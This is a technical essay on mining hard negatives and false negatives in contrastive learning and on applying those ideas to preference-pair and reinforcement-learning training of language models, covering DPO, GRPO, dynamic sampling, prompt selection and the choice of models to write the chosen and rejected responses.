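The easy negative teaches nothing. Its loss is zero and stays zero if the embeddings move slightly, so its gradient is zero as well.

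### Why random negatives stop teaching

As training spreads the embeddings out, nearly all randomly chosen negatives become easy. *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (Wu, Manmatha and colleagues, 2017) explains this geometrically. If points are spread evenly over a unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, the distance between two random points is close to $\sqrt{2}$, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, or 0.06 for 128 dimensions. In the example above, a negative produces a loss only if its squared distance is below 0.7. That means a distance below 0.84, about nine standard deviations below the average, so a random negative would almost never produce a loss.

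Dense retrieval has the same difficulty. A dense retrieval model embeds questions and passages of text, then returns the passages closest to the question. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, argue that a small random batch from a collection of millions will rarely contain a difficult passage. They searched the whole collection and drew each negative from the 200 passages closest to the question. This set changes as the model learns, so they repeated the search every 10,000 training batches with a recent version of the model.

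The test used MS MARCO, a large set of web-search questions, with a score that is 1 if the first relevant passage comes first in the results, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. After the same initial training, random negatives gave an average score of 0.280, and negatives found by searching the whole collection gave 0.330. Taking the hardest negative within each random batch gave 0.279, so careful selection did not help when the candidates were poor.

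In *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for Efficient Hard Negative Sampling in Contrastive Learning*, Deuser, Hausenblas and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when matching photographs of places taken from different viewpoints. On their most difficult test, the top result was right 36.1% of the time with random negatives, 36.3% with the hardest in each batch, and 59.9% with the hardest in the whole dataset. On an easier test, where random negatives already reached 97.7%, searching the whole dataset added one percentage point.

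### Why FaceNet avoided the hardest negatives

Schroff and colleagues advise against always using the hardest negative. Mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the hardest examples, and early in training the network could collapse, giving every face the same embedding.

The loss formula helps explain the collapse. A hard negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, so its loss is above the margin of 0.2. If the network gives every face the same embedding, all distances are zero and every triplet has a loss of 0.2. Collapsing therefore lowers the loss on a batch of only hard negatives, but raises it on semi-hard negatives, whose loss is already below 0.2. So Schroff and colleagues trained on semi-hard negatives, which they looked for within batches of about 1,800 photographs.

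However, semi-hard negatives run out. Wu and colleagues point out that these negatives occupy a narrow band of distances, and that the network stops improving once it has pushed all the negatives out of that band. They see signs of this in FaceNet, where progress slowed drastically after 500 hours of a training run that lasted 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

They also found two faults in how the triplet loss treats the hardest negatives. When a negative almost coincides with the anchor, small random errors in the embeddings largely determine the direction in which the loss pushes it. The push is also weak, because with squared distances its strength is proportional to the distance from the anchor. A negative at a squared distance of 0.01 is pushed only one-seventh as strongly as a positive at 0.5 is pulled, so the points gather in one place.

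To fix this, they used plain distances, which make the push equally strong everywhere, and drew negatives evenly from the whole range of distances, with a cap on how often the rarest ones appear. They measured how often the nearest neighbour of a product photograph showed the same product. For the triplet loss with plain distances, this rose from 47.4% with semi-hard negatives to 54.5% with the new sampling. For another loss they designed, it was 37.5% with random negatives, 61.0% with semi-hard ones and 61.7% with the new sampling. Most of the gain with that loss came from abandoning random negatives, and it mattered little which of the other two methods replaced them.

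Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues identified a further cause of collapse, which they call entanglement, in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (2020). A change to the network's parameters moves similar images in similar ways, so if a negative is very close to the anchor, pulling the anchor towards the positive moves the negative in the same direction. They therefore removed the pull for hard triplets and kept only the push on the negative. On a dataset of hotel photographs, where many triplets remain hard throughout training, this raised the share of correct top results from 18.8% with semi-hard negatives to 29.2%. On a clothing dataset with few hard triplets, the share rose from 90.6% to 90.9%.

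The hardest negatives are usable if the loss can handle them. Deuser and colleagues trained on them with InfoNCE, a loss that compares one positive with many negatives at once, and cite earlier work in which it avoided the collapse. However, changing the loss function cannot correct a wrong label.

### Hard negatives and false negatives

*Bayesian Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2024) illustrates the difference between hard and false negatives with a photograph of a dog as the anchor. A wolf is a hard negative because it looks like the dog but belongs to another class. A second dog is a false negative if training treats it as a negative. False negatives are common in self-supervised learning because there are no class labels. The positive is an altered copy of the anchor, such as a cropped version, and every other image counts as a negative.

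Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, state two principles for choosing negatives. They should be true negatives, meaning that they belong to a different class from the anchor, and the most useful ones are those the model currently represents as similar to the anchor. Both principles can be followed when class labels are reliable, but they conflict when there are no labels, because the items most similar to the anchor are also the most likely to share its class.

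Their method is a compromise. It first favours similar items by drawing each candidate $x'$ in proportion to

$$e^{\kappa\, s(x,x')}\, p(x'),$$

where $s$ is its similarity to the anchor $x$, $p$ is how common it is in the data, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly to prefer hard negatives. It then estimates how much of the resulting loss comes from items of the anchor's own class, using altered copies of the anchor as a stand-in for them, and subtracts that part. This corrects the average without identifying any individual false negative. The estimate is only approximate, and Robinson and colleagues note that its errors do more damage as $\kappa$ rises, so the best setting is a trade-off.

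How quickly does the risk grow? The statistical model of Liu and colleagues gives an answer. Let $\tau$ be the share of supposed negatives that are false, and let $A$ be the probability that the model ranks a true positive above a true negative. For the items most similar to the anchor, their formulas imply

$$P(\text{false}) = \frac{\tau A}{\tau A + (1-\tau)(1-A)}.$$

Suppose 10% of the negatives are false. If a model ranks at random ($A = 0.5$), 10% of the negatives it ranks as most similar are also false. At $A = 0.9$ the figure is 50%, and at $A = 0.99$ it is 92%. The exact numbers depend on the assumed distributions, but the reason for the rise is general. As a model improves, it pushes more of the true negatives away, so false negatives make up a larger share of those that still look similar. *RRRA* (2025) makes the same point about retrieval models that mine their own negatives.

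In *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained an image model without labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes, and varied which negatives it used. Training with only the hardest 5% came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy reached with all negatives, while training with only the easiest 95% fell about 5 points short. But removing the hardest 0.1% raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.3% when the loss concentrated strongly on hard negatives.

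They then used the class labels, which the model had never seen, to split that hardest 0.1% in two. Removing only the images of the anchor's own class (the false negatives) raised accuracy to 66.4%, which accounts for the whole improvement. Removing only the images of other classes (the true negatives) lowered it to 63.7%. So the false negatives caused the harm, and the hardest true negatives were worth keeping. Both effects were small at the default setting, which spreads the loss more evenly over the negatives.

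### How often mined negatives are false

Researchers have measured false negatives most in text retrieval, because its training data are so incomplete. Annotators usually mark one or two relevant passages per question, and every other passage counts as irrelevant, even if nobody has read it. *RocketQA* (2020) manually checked the unmarked passages that a model ranked highest for 100 questions and found that about 70% were relevant or nearly relevant.

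More recently, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to check far more data in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*. GPT-4o-mini scanned the negatives in seven widely used training sets, and GPT-4o rechecked those it flagged. The researchers counted at least one false negative in 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO training questions, or 67%, although the paper's text gives 56%. In a set about scientific papers, only 3% of questions had one. The share of negatives that were false is far lower than the share of questions affected, because an MS MARCO question comes with 25 negatives and most of the affected questions across the seven sets had just one false negative.

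*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports figures per negative for the same training sets. A language model first copied out any part of a passage that helped answer the question, then ranked these extracts. Passages that answered better than the marked one became positives, those with a weaker answer were dropped as ambiguous, and those with no answer stayed as negatives. Of ten negatives per question, Qwen3-32B turned an average of 1.6 into positives and dropped 2.2, while the smaller Qwen3-8B turned 3.1 into positives and dropped 3.9. Since both models judged the same data, the measured rate of false negatives depends a good deal on the judge as well as the data.

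False negatives are also a problem beyond text. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, a 2026 study of models that match images with captions, found that 47% to 70% of the items in the models' top-ten lists were correct matches. Mining those lists for negatives without checking them would therefore produce many false negatives.

### Filtering and relabelling

A similarity limit is the safeguard against false negatives that takes the least computation. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes a family of models for searching page images, keeps only negatives whose similarity to the query is less than 95% of the positive's. If the positive scores 0.80, the limit removes any negative scoring 0.76 or higher. It removes true negatives as well as false ones, and Thakur and colleagues object that a single threshold doesn't account for how much scores vary between questions.

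The alternative is to have a language model read the passages. Thakur and colleagues and Choi and colleagues trained the same small retrieval model on the same seven sets, so their results are roughly comparable. The score measures the quality of the first ten search results, averaged over 16 test sets:

| Treatment of suspected false negatives | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.508 |
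| Drop the whole training question | GPT-4o | 0.506 |
| Drop the false negatives | GPT-4o | 0.511 |
| Turn them into positives | GPT-4o | 0.515 |
| Apply the 95% limit | A reranking model | 0.511 |
| Turn the better answers into positives, drop the ambiguous | Qwen3-32B | 0.521 |
| The same | Qwen3-8B | 0.501 |

The gains are modest, at most 1.3 points. Relabelling false negatives worked better than deleting them, probably because they contain correct answers that deletion throws away. Dropping the whole question was worse than doing nothing, since it also discarded good negatives.

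The last row shows that cleaning with the weaker judge made the data worse. The two judges did not differ much in how well they agreed with people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Qwen3-32B scored 0.37 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.31. But the smaller model changed or removed seven in ten negatives, and Choi and colleagues suggest that these included many informative hard ones. Stronger judges also make mistakes. When a question asked which of two magazines, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, is about food, GPT-4o flagged a passage on a third, *Food & Wine*, as a relevant answer.

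### Carrying the ideas over to preference pairs

Each part of a triplet has a counterpart in a preference pair:

| Contrastive learning | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Anchor | Prompt |
| Positive | Chosen response |
| Negative | Rejected response |
| How much closer the positive is than the negative | Implicit margin |
| Hard negative | Rejected response that the policy has not yet learned to rank below the chosen one |
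| False negative | Rejected response that is as good as the chosen one, or better |

The DPO loss is also closely related to the triplet loss. *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2017) replaces the sharp cut-off in the triplet loss with a smooth curve, $\ln(1+e^{z})$, where $z = d(a,p) - d(a,n)$. The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m) = \ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the implicit margin. This is the same curve, with $-m$ in place of the difference in distances $z$.

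DPO's gradient weight favours hard negatives, so DPO follows one of Robinson and colleagues' principles without any mining. However, it does nothing to ensure that those are true negatives.

The formula for $P(\text{false})$ also applies to preference pairs. Let $\tau$ be the share of wrong labels and $A$ the share of pairs that the policy orders correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent, the formula gives the probability that a label is wrong when the policy disagrees with it. If 10% of labels are wrong, the percentages worked out above apply unchanged. As the policy improves, a label it disagrees with is therefore more likely to be wrong, even if the labeller has not become worse. This is useful only if the policy's ordering is informative, because at $A = 0.5$ a label is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the policy disagrees with it.

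### Where the comparison breaks down

Preference labels are relative, unlike labels for whether two photographs show the same person. A response that scores 7 out of 10 is chosen when paired with one that scores 5 and rejected when paired with one that scores 9, so a rejected response can be excellent without being a false negative. The most successful repair in retrieval is to make a falsely rejected passage a second positive. This has no direct equivalent for preference pairs, because each pair needs one winner. The developer can swap the two responses or drop the pair, but swapping doesn't fix a near-tie, where neither order is right.

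The error rates don't carry over to preference pairs either. Most false negatives in retrieval are passages that nobody had judged, while a labeller has normally compared both responses in a preference pair. Self-play fine-tuning is an exception, because it rejects the policy's own response without comparing it with the human-written one. Its false negatives should become more common as the policy catches up with the human writers, much as they do when negatives are mined without being checked. Training with an automatic checker is closer to face recognition, since an answer is right or wrong whatever it is paired with.

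DPO's loss also never reaches zero, so an easy preference pair always keeps a little weight, whereas deleting an easy triplet leaves the update unchanged. A thousand pairs at an implicit margin of 5 have about as much total weight as 13 pairs at margin 0. This matters if the easy pairs share a feature, such as longer chosen responses.

DPO also has no required margin, so there is no semi-hard band unless the developer picks a threshold. Even then, the implicit margin can't sort pairs just after the reference model is reset, because every pair's margin is zero, which is the boundary between hard and semi-hard. The kind of collapse seen with the triplet loss is less harmful in DPO. A triplet network that makes all distances equal is useless, but a DPO model whose implicit margins are all zero may simply have returned to the reference model.

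The main difference between contrastive learning and DPO is what training does to the negative. A face recognition network moves a photograph's embedding to another point on a unit sphere, where squared distances cannot exceed 4, and the photograph stays in the dataset. DPO makes the model less likely to write the rejected response, and the log probability of that response can fall without limit. Xiong and colleagues searched the same collection of passages each time they needed new negatives, whereas a policy that learns from its own responses writes a new collection every round. Successful training then removes the mistakes that would have served as hard negatives in the next round.

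Lowering one response's probability can also affect the other. For a small step on a single pair, the changes in log probability are proportional to

$$\text{chosen: } \|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2,$$

where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the two responses' log probabilities, as before. Suppose they have lengths 1 and 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8, so that $g_c\cdot g_r = 1.6$. The chosen response then changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4. The margin grows as intended, but both responses become less likely, which is likelihood displacement.

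This is the reverse of the entanglement in the triplet loss, where pulling the positive closer also brings a similar negative closer. Here, pushing down the rejected response also lowers a similar chosen response. Xuan and colleagues removed the pull and kept the push, but doing that in DPO would remove the only term that raises the chosen response. DPO needs the opposite remedy, and Pang and colleagues' extra term acts in that direction by raising the chosen response directly.

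## Choosing prompts on which the model's responses still differ

Once the policy has mastered a prompt, all of its responses may be good, leaving no hard negatives to mine. A better rule for picking pairs can't help in that case, so the developer has to change the prompts.

### How often all the samples agree

Suppose an automatic checker marks each response right or wrong, and the policy answers a given prompt correctly with probability $p$. If it writes eight independent responses, the chance that all eight get the same mark is

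$$p^8 + (1-p)^8.$$

When they all agree, the prompt gives no preference pair, and GRPO has nothing to learn from it either. The last column shows how many such prompts one has to sample, on average, to find one with both right and wrong responses:

| Success rate | Chance that all eight agree | Prompts sampled per usable prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 1.8 |
| 95% or 5% | 66% | 3.0 |
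| 99% or 1% | 92% | 13 |

Finding a usable prompt therefore takes about seven times as much sampling when the model improves from 90% to 99%. Drawing more responses to the same prompt also requires heavy sampling, since at 99% it takes 69 responses to have an even chance of at least one mistake.

The average success rate over all prompts is a poor guide to how many are usable. An average of 50% could mean that the model succeeds about half the time on nearly every prompt, so nearly all are usable, or that it always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, so none are. A single group of responses that all succeed or all fail is also weak evidence that a prompt is no longer useful. On a prompt with a 90% success rate, this happens 43% of the time, so a developer who permanently deletes such prompts after one try will lose many good ones.

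### When a reward model scores the responses

A reward model gives finely graded scores, so eight responses rarely tie and nearly every prompt keeps yielding a pair. What shrinks instead is the spread of the scores. The effect is clearest in policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes GRPO and the older PPO. If $V(x)$ is the policy's average reward on a prompt, the gradient that raises it is

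$$\nabla_\theta V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - V(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Each response changes the policy in proportion to how far its score is from the average. If all the probable responses score nearly the same, each change is small, whether the scores are high or low.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turned this into a bound:

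$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,J\cdot \mathrm{SD}(r)^{2/3}.$$

Here $\mathrm{SD}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses, $L$ is the response length, and $J$ is the greatest sensitivity of the model's raw token scores to its parameters. If $L$ and $J$ stay the same, an eightfold fall in the standard deviation lowers the bound fourfold. The bound applies to the expected gradient for one prompt and assumes that rewards lie in a fixed range. Adam does not correct for a prompt's low standard deviation, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, to which that prompt still contributes little.

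The experiments used small models of the time, such as GPT-2. In three of seven text-generation datasets, the model's responses to many prompts received low rewards that barely varied, and reinforcement learning did little to improve those rewards. Poor exploration could also have caused this, so Razin and colleagues ran classification tasks with few enough possible outputs to compute the gradient exactly. The model still learned extremely slowly with reinforcement learning on inputs whose rewards varied little, but it learned them quickly with supervised fine-tuning.

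On the NarrativeQA dataset, reinforcement learning reached a reward of 0.10 on its own and 0.54 after an initial round of supervised fine-tuning. Higher learning rates, higher temperatures and a bonus for randomness did not help. A shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the steps, led to 96% of the reward reached after the full phase. Initial supervised fine-tuning is suited to prompts on which the policy fails every time, but it doesn't help with prompts the policy has already mastered.

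The reward model can also cause the problem by scoring good and bad responses almost alike. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this bound tenfold, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps.

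To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, all normalised to a common scale. One ranked all responses perfectly but gave them similar scores. It raised the true reward more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Accuracy mattered more later, because the true reward levelled off and could fall during long training on an imperfect reward model. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance was too inaccurate to produce the best policy.

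Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that separated responses well in the first round may hardly separate them in the fourth.

DPO still updates the model when two responses are close in quality, because its loss ignores how much better the preferred one is. Once the difference in quality is smaller than the labeller's errors, though, the update becomes mostly noise.

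GRPO has a similar weakness. It calculates each response's advantage by dividing the response's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) show in *ThinkPrior* that with right-or-wrong rewards, the squared advantages of eight responses add up to 7 whenever the group contains both right and wrong responses. The same algebra holds for a reward model's scores, so eight nearly identical scores give advantages as large as eight very different ones. Developers using DPO or GRPO therefore have to remove for themselves the prompts whose responses get similar scores.

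### Dropping prompts after sampling

The best-known way to choose such prompts is dynamic sampling, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DAPO*, a variant of GRPO. They sample 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, discard the prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, and sample further prompts until the batch is full. Without this step, the share of all-correct prompts kept rising during training, so each batch contained fewer prompts useful for training.

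Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50% when Yu and colleagues added dynamic sampling, the last of several changes. This was the largest gain from any of the changes, although their order may have affected it. Yu and colleagues report that total training time changed little, because a few very long responses largely determine generation time and the model needed fewer training steps.

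Other papers report that dynamic sampling takes more computation. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which trains a model for Chinese school mathematics, had to generate up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. It reduced the waste by saving surplus usable responses for the next batch. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling added over 25% to the computation time per step and held accuracy back after about step 75. The paper suggests that the filter may remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only the bad ones. But the rule in *DAPO* keeps or drops all of a prompt's responses together, so the result may reflect a different implementation.

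Refilling the batch probably helps less in iterative DPO, because prompts without a pair drop out anyway and refilling only keeps the batch size constant. In the mixed-task run of Lanchantin and colleagues, where about half of the mathematics problems gave no pair, refilling would have roughly doubled the number of pairs per batch but required about twice as much sampling.

Dynamic sampling also discards most hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises it for narrowing training to problems of medium difficulty, and proposes drawing more samples for harder prompts. If the model answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time, 32 samples contain both right and wrong responses 81% of the time, compared with 34% for eight. Spreading the same 32 samples over four such prompts would give 1.35 usable prompts on average, so drawing more samples per prompt makes each hard prompt more likely to be usable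 but reduces the total number of pairs.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that dynamic sampling also penalises wrong responses too heavily on hard prompts. With eight samples and a 10% success rate, filtering multiplies the average penalty for a wrong response by 1.92, while the average reward for a right one hardly changes. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is doubtful because filtering does not change the advantages within any group it keeps, and these still sum to zero. The average penalty rises only because filtering removes the all-wrong groups, whose penalties were zero, from the average.

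Their remedy did work, though. It doubled the advantage of correct responses when fewer than half of a prompt's responses were correct. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was about 5 points higher than with the best alternative, for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. GRPO may simply give rare successes too little weight.

When only a few of the responses to a prompt are right, or only a few are wrong, the policy can also start partway through a solution. In *MARGE*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) had it continue from intermediate points of a correct solution on hard prompts and of an incorrect one on easy prompts. This made the rarer outcome more common. It also produced DPO pairs that share an opening and differ only in the later steps. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gained 7.9 points on the MATH benchmark. The method needs at least one solution of the rarer kind, so it cannot help when the samples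 are all right or all wrong.

Any filter that keeps only problems on which responses disagree can also concentrate errors in the answer key. Suppose 2% of 10,000 problems have a wrong reference answer. The policy gives that wrong answer 10% of the time on these problems and solves the others 99% of the time. With eight samples per problem, about 757 of the 9,800 sound problems pass the filter, along with 114 of the 200 faulty ones. Faulty problems now make up 13% of the data, up from 2%, and their pairs reward the wrong answer. As with false negatives in retrieval, bad labels make up a larger share of the examples that still look difficult as the model improves. A developer can look for faulty problems by checking whether most of the supposedly wrong responses give the same answer.

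### Predicting which prompts are worth sampling

Dynamic sampling generates responses before discarding them. Several newer methods instead try to predict whether a prompt's responses will differ. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), GRESO skips prompts whose past rewards suggest that the responses will agree. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a difficulty estimator alongside the policy and keeps prompts with intermediate predicted success rates. *LEEPS* (2026) reserves part of the effort for prompts whose usefulness is still uncertain.

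Uncertainty about a prompt's success rate affects the chance of getting a mixed group, meaning one with both successes and failures. If the rate is known to be 50%, a group of eight responses will be mixed 99% of the time. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the estimate is still 50%, but the chance of a mixed group is only 78%. Sha and colleagues therefore average this chance over all plausible success rates, which favours prompts whose difficulty is better known.

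The method takes its starting estimates from a smaller model, which answers every prompt 16 times before training begins, and then updates them with the policy's own results. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained this way on 250 problems for 60 steps, 14% of the groups in the first ten steps had uniform rewards, compared with 38% under random selection. GRESO and another history-based method did no better than random selection over those steps because they had little history to use.

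The better groups did not clearly produce a better model. Over 16 runs each, final accuracy was about the same with the smaller model's estimates as with an uninformative start. Combining the method with dynamic sampling gave the clearest benefit, cutting the number of generated responses by 10.6% at the same accuracy of 60.5%. This saved about 875 responses per run, but the initial estimates took 4,000 responses from the smaller model. Making these estimates is therefore worthwhile mainly for developers who reuse a set of prompts many times.

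Over many rounds, old results keep the estimated success rate from catching up with the policy. If a prompt has 22 successes in 44 counted attempts and the policy then masters it, three groups of eight successful attempts raise the estimate only to 68%, so the selector would keep choosing the prompt. Giving old results less weight would fix this but make the estimates noisier.

Open-ended prompts have no success rate to predict. For these, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, choose groups of prompts by how the policy ranks the resulting pairs. They first generate pairs for a random 3% of the prompts and use them to train an embedding model that places each prompt close to its pair. This lets them cluster all the prompts by the kind of pair they are likely to produce. They then sample a few prompts from a cluster, generate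 pairs, and give each pair the score

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x),$$

which is high when the policy favours the rejected response. The next prompts come from clusters with a high average score, with a bonus for clusters they have rarely sampled.

They tested this on Llama-3-8B over three rounds of DPO. Computation is in units of 10¹⁸ operations, and the other columns are average scores:

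| Prompts used per round | Computation | Tests with fixed answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 5.82 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| 30% chosen by cluster | 5.97 | 42.79 | 61.88 |
| All | 19.80 | 42.43 | 61.95 |

The chosen 30% did about as well as the full set with less than a third of the computation. Zhang and colleagues justify their score as an estimate of the gradient's length, but this does not follow, because just after a reset the DPO gradient depends on how fast this difference in log probability changes with the parameters, not on how large it is.

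A high score can also mean that the label is wrong. Averaging over a cluster gives some protection against random labels, because they make the rejected response the more probable one about half the time and the scores cancel, but it does not protect against a consistent bias. Longer responses usually have a lower total log probability, so a reward model that favours length raises the score, and sampling may shift towards the clusters where that bias is strongest. With a weaker reward model, the method still beat random selection on the open-ended tests, by 59.69 to 56.28 for Llama-3-8B. The clusters may also be unreliable for unusual prompts that the initial 3% does not represent.

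### Writing harder prompts

If the set of prompts never changes, selection eventually runs out of prompts on which the model's responses still differ. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, therefore create new prompts between rounds. After a round of DPO, the policy answers each prompt several times and a reward model scores the responses. Ye and colleagues then sample prompts with probability proportional to the gap between the best and worst scores, and a language model rewrites these into more complex or more varied ones. The policy then trains on the new prompts.

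They started from Gemma-2-9B with 10,000 prompts. The first round of DPO raised its Arena-Hard score from 41.3 to 51.6, and the second round depended heavily on the prompts:

| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Old prompts, favouring large gaps | 55.3 |
| Rewritten, favouring small gaps | 52.3 |
| Rewritten, favouring high variance in scores | 54.8 |
| Rewritten, drawn at random | 57.5 |
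| Rewritten, favouring large gaps | 60.1 |
| New prompts, mostly written by people | 59.8 |

Rewriting and selection both helped, and together they helped as much as 10,000 new prompts. The gain was mostly limited to this demanding benchmark, as the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose only from 55.0% to 55.4%. Over three rounds of rewriting, the prompts became more complex and shifted towards mathematics and coding, which a developer of a general assistant may not want.

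The poor result for variance is odd. Prompts with a large gap between best and worst scores usually have high variance too, so the two rules should choose similar prompts. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that favouring prompts with high predicted variance beat random selection when rewards were given for individual reasoning steps. The five-point difference between the two rules may be partly due to chance.

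Neither measure can separate real differences in quality from the labeller's errors. Under the earlier model of a noisy labeller, the gap in its scores is proportional to $\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2}$, where $\tau$ is the spread in true quality and $\nu$ is the size of the errors. For example, a clear prompt might have $\tau = 1$ and $\nu = 0.5$, and a confusing one $\tau = 0.2$ and $\nu = 1.5$. The confusing prompt then has the larger measured gap, by 1.51 to 1.12, although the true gap in quality between its paired responses is about 34 times smaller.

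Rewriting can make this worse with every round. A rewritten prompt may contain contradictory demands or refer to a document that isn't there. No response to it is good, so the scores differ mostly because of scoring errors, and the prompt is selected for further rewriting because the gap is large. Ye and colleagues kept the reward model fixed, and acknowledge that new prompts can move outside the range on which it is reliable. If an independent judge finds a much smaller gap than the reward model does on a sample of the rewritten prompts, the developer should discard those prompts before generating the next batch from them.

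## Choosing which models write the chosen and rejected responses

When the policy's responses to a prompt no longer differ much, the developer can get one or both of them from another model. The main options are:

| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | What the developer hopes to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Current policy | Pairs that target the policy's present mistakes |
| Current policy | Older checkpoint or smaller model | A rejected response that is clearly worse |
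| Further-trained copy of the policy | Older checkpoint | A better chosen response as well |
| Stronger model | Current policy or smaller model | Good answers that the policy can't yet write |
| Small model | Even smaller model | Usable pairs without any strong model |

Research on these options seems contradictory. Some experiments show that it matters a great deal which model writes the rejected response, while others show that the chosen response matters far more. Still others show that a policy can improve by training on pairs in which both responses are worse than its own.

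### Older rejected responses and newer chosen ones

Wang and colleagues designed a remedy for the shrinking gap they had measured in self-rewarding training. Each round has two phases. In the first, called anchored rejection, the current policy and the initial model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current policy scores all fourteen. The current policy's highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one. The initial model's lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one, unless one of the current policy's responses scored lower. Training with DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.

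In the second phase, called future-guided chosen, the temporary model writes seven more responses and the current policy scores them. The best new response replaces the existing chosen response if it scores higher. The rejected response stays the same. The current policy then trains on the revised pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

Because each round of their method takes two DPO runs, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. With their method, Llama 3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. The length-corrected win rates were 27.94% and 19.92%. The two methods used the same number of training runs, but the new one needed 50% more sampling. It draws 21 responses per prompt in each of two rounds, for a total of 42, while the ordinary method draws seven in each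 of four rounds, for a total of 28.

They also tested anchored rejection without the second phase. Lining up the win rates by the number of DPO runs shows where the gain comes from:

| DPO runs so far | Ordinary self-rewarding | Anchored rejection only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.99% | 11.61% | – |
| 2 | 15.71% | 19.69% | 19.07% |
| 3 | 17.08% | 27.20% | – |
| 4 | 19.69% | 29.06% | 29.44% |

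Anchored rejection accounts for nearly all of the gain. As expected, it made little difference in the first run, because the initial model and the current policy are the same at that point. The future model added almost nothing to the win rate for a given number of runs, though it raised the final length-corrected win rate from 25.73% to 27.94%.

Old mistakes are surprisingly helpful, given that the policy has already learned to avoid many of them. One possible reason is that the policy judges its own responses poorly. A weaker model's worst response is probably worse than the policy's responses, even if the policy can barely rank those. The other results fit this explanation fairly well. For Llama 3.1-70B, which is presumably a better judge, the method raised the win rate only from 32.91% to 33.66%. With AutoJ-13B as an outside judge, the 8B model's final win rate rose from 28.94% to 35.40%,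 but its length-corrected rate barely changed, from 19.59% to 19.87%.

### Rejected responses from smaller models

Cai and colleagues studied a common training setup in which a stronger model writes the chosen response and the policy writes the rejected one. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GPT-4o's solutions to programming exercises, then ran DPO on about 24,000 other exercises. The chosen response was always a GPT-4o solution that had passed its tests, and the rejected response always failed at least one test. Only the model that wrote the rejected response varied.

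The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved a held-out exercise, with four attempts at each. The second column is for further fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone:

| Policy | No rejected responses | Rejected: the policy itself | Rejected: same model before fine-tuning | Rejected: best smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
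| 32B | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 67.5 |

In all 18 combinations of a policy and a smaller Qwen2.5 model, rejected responses from the smaller model worked better than either kind of self-written rejected response. For the 7B, 14B and 32B policies, training against their own mistakes was worse than using no rejected responses. The smaller models also needed between 0.9% and 50.1% of the computation that the original model of the policy's size needed.

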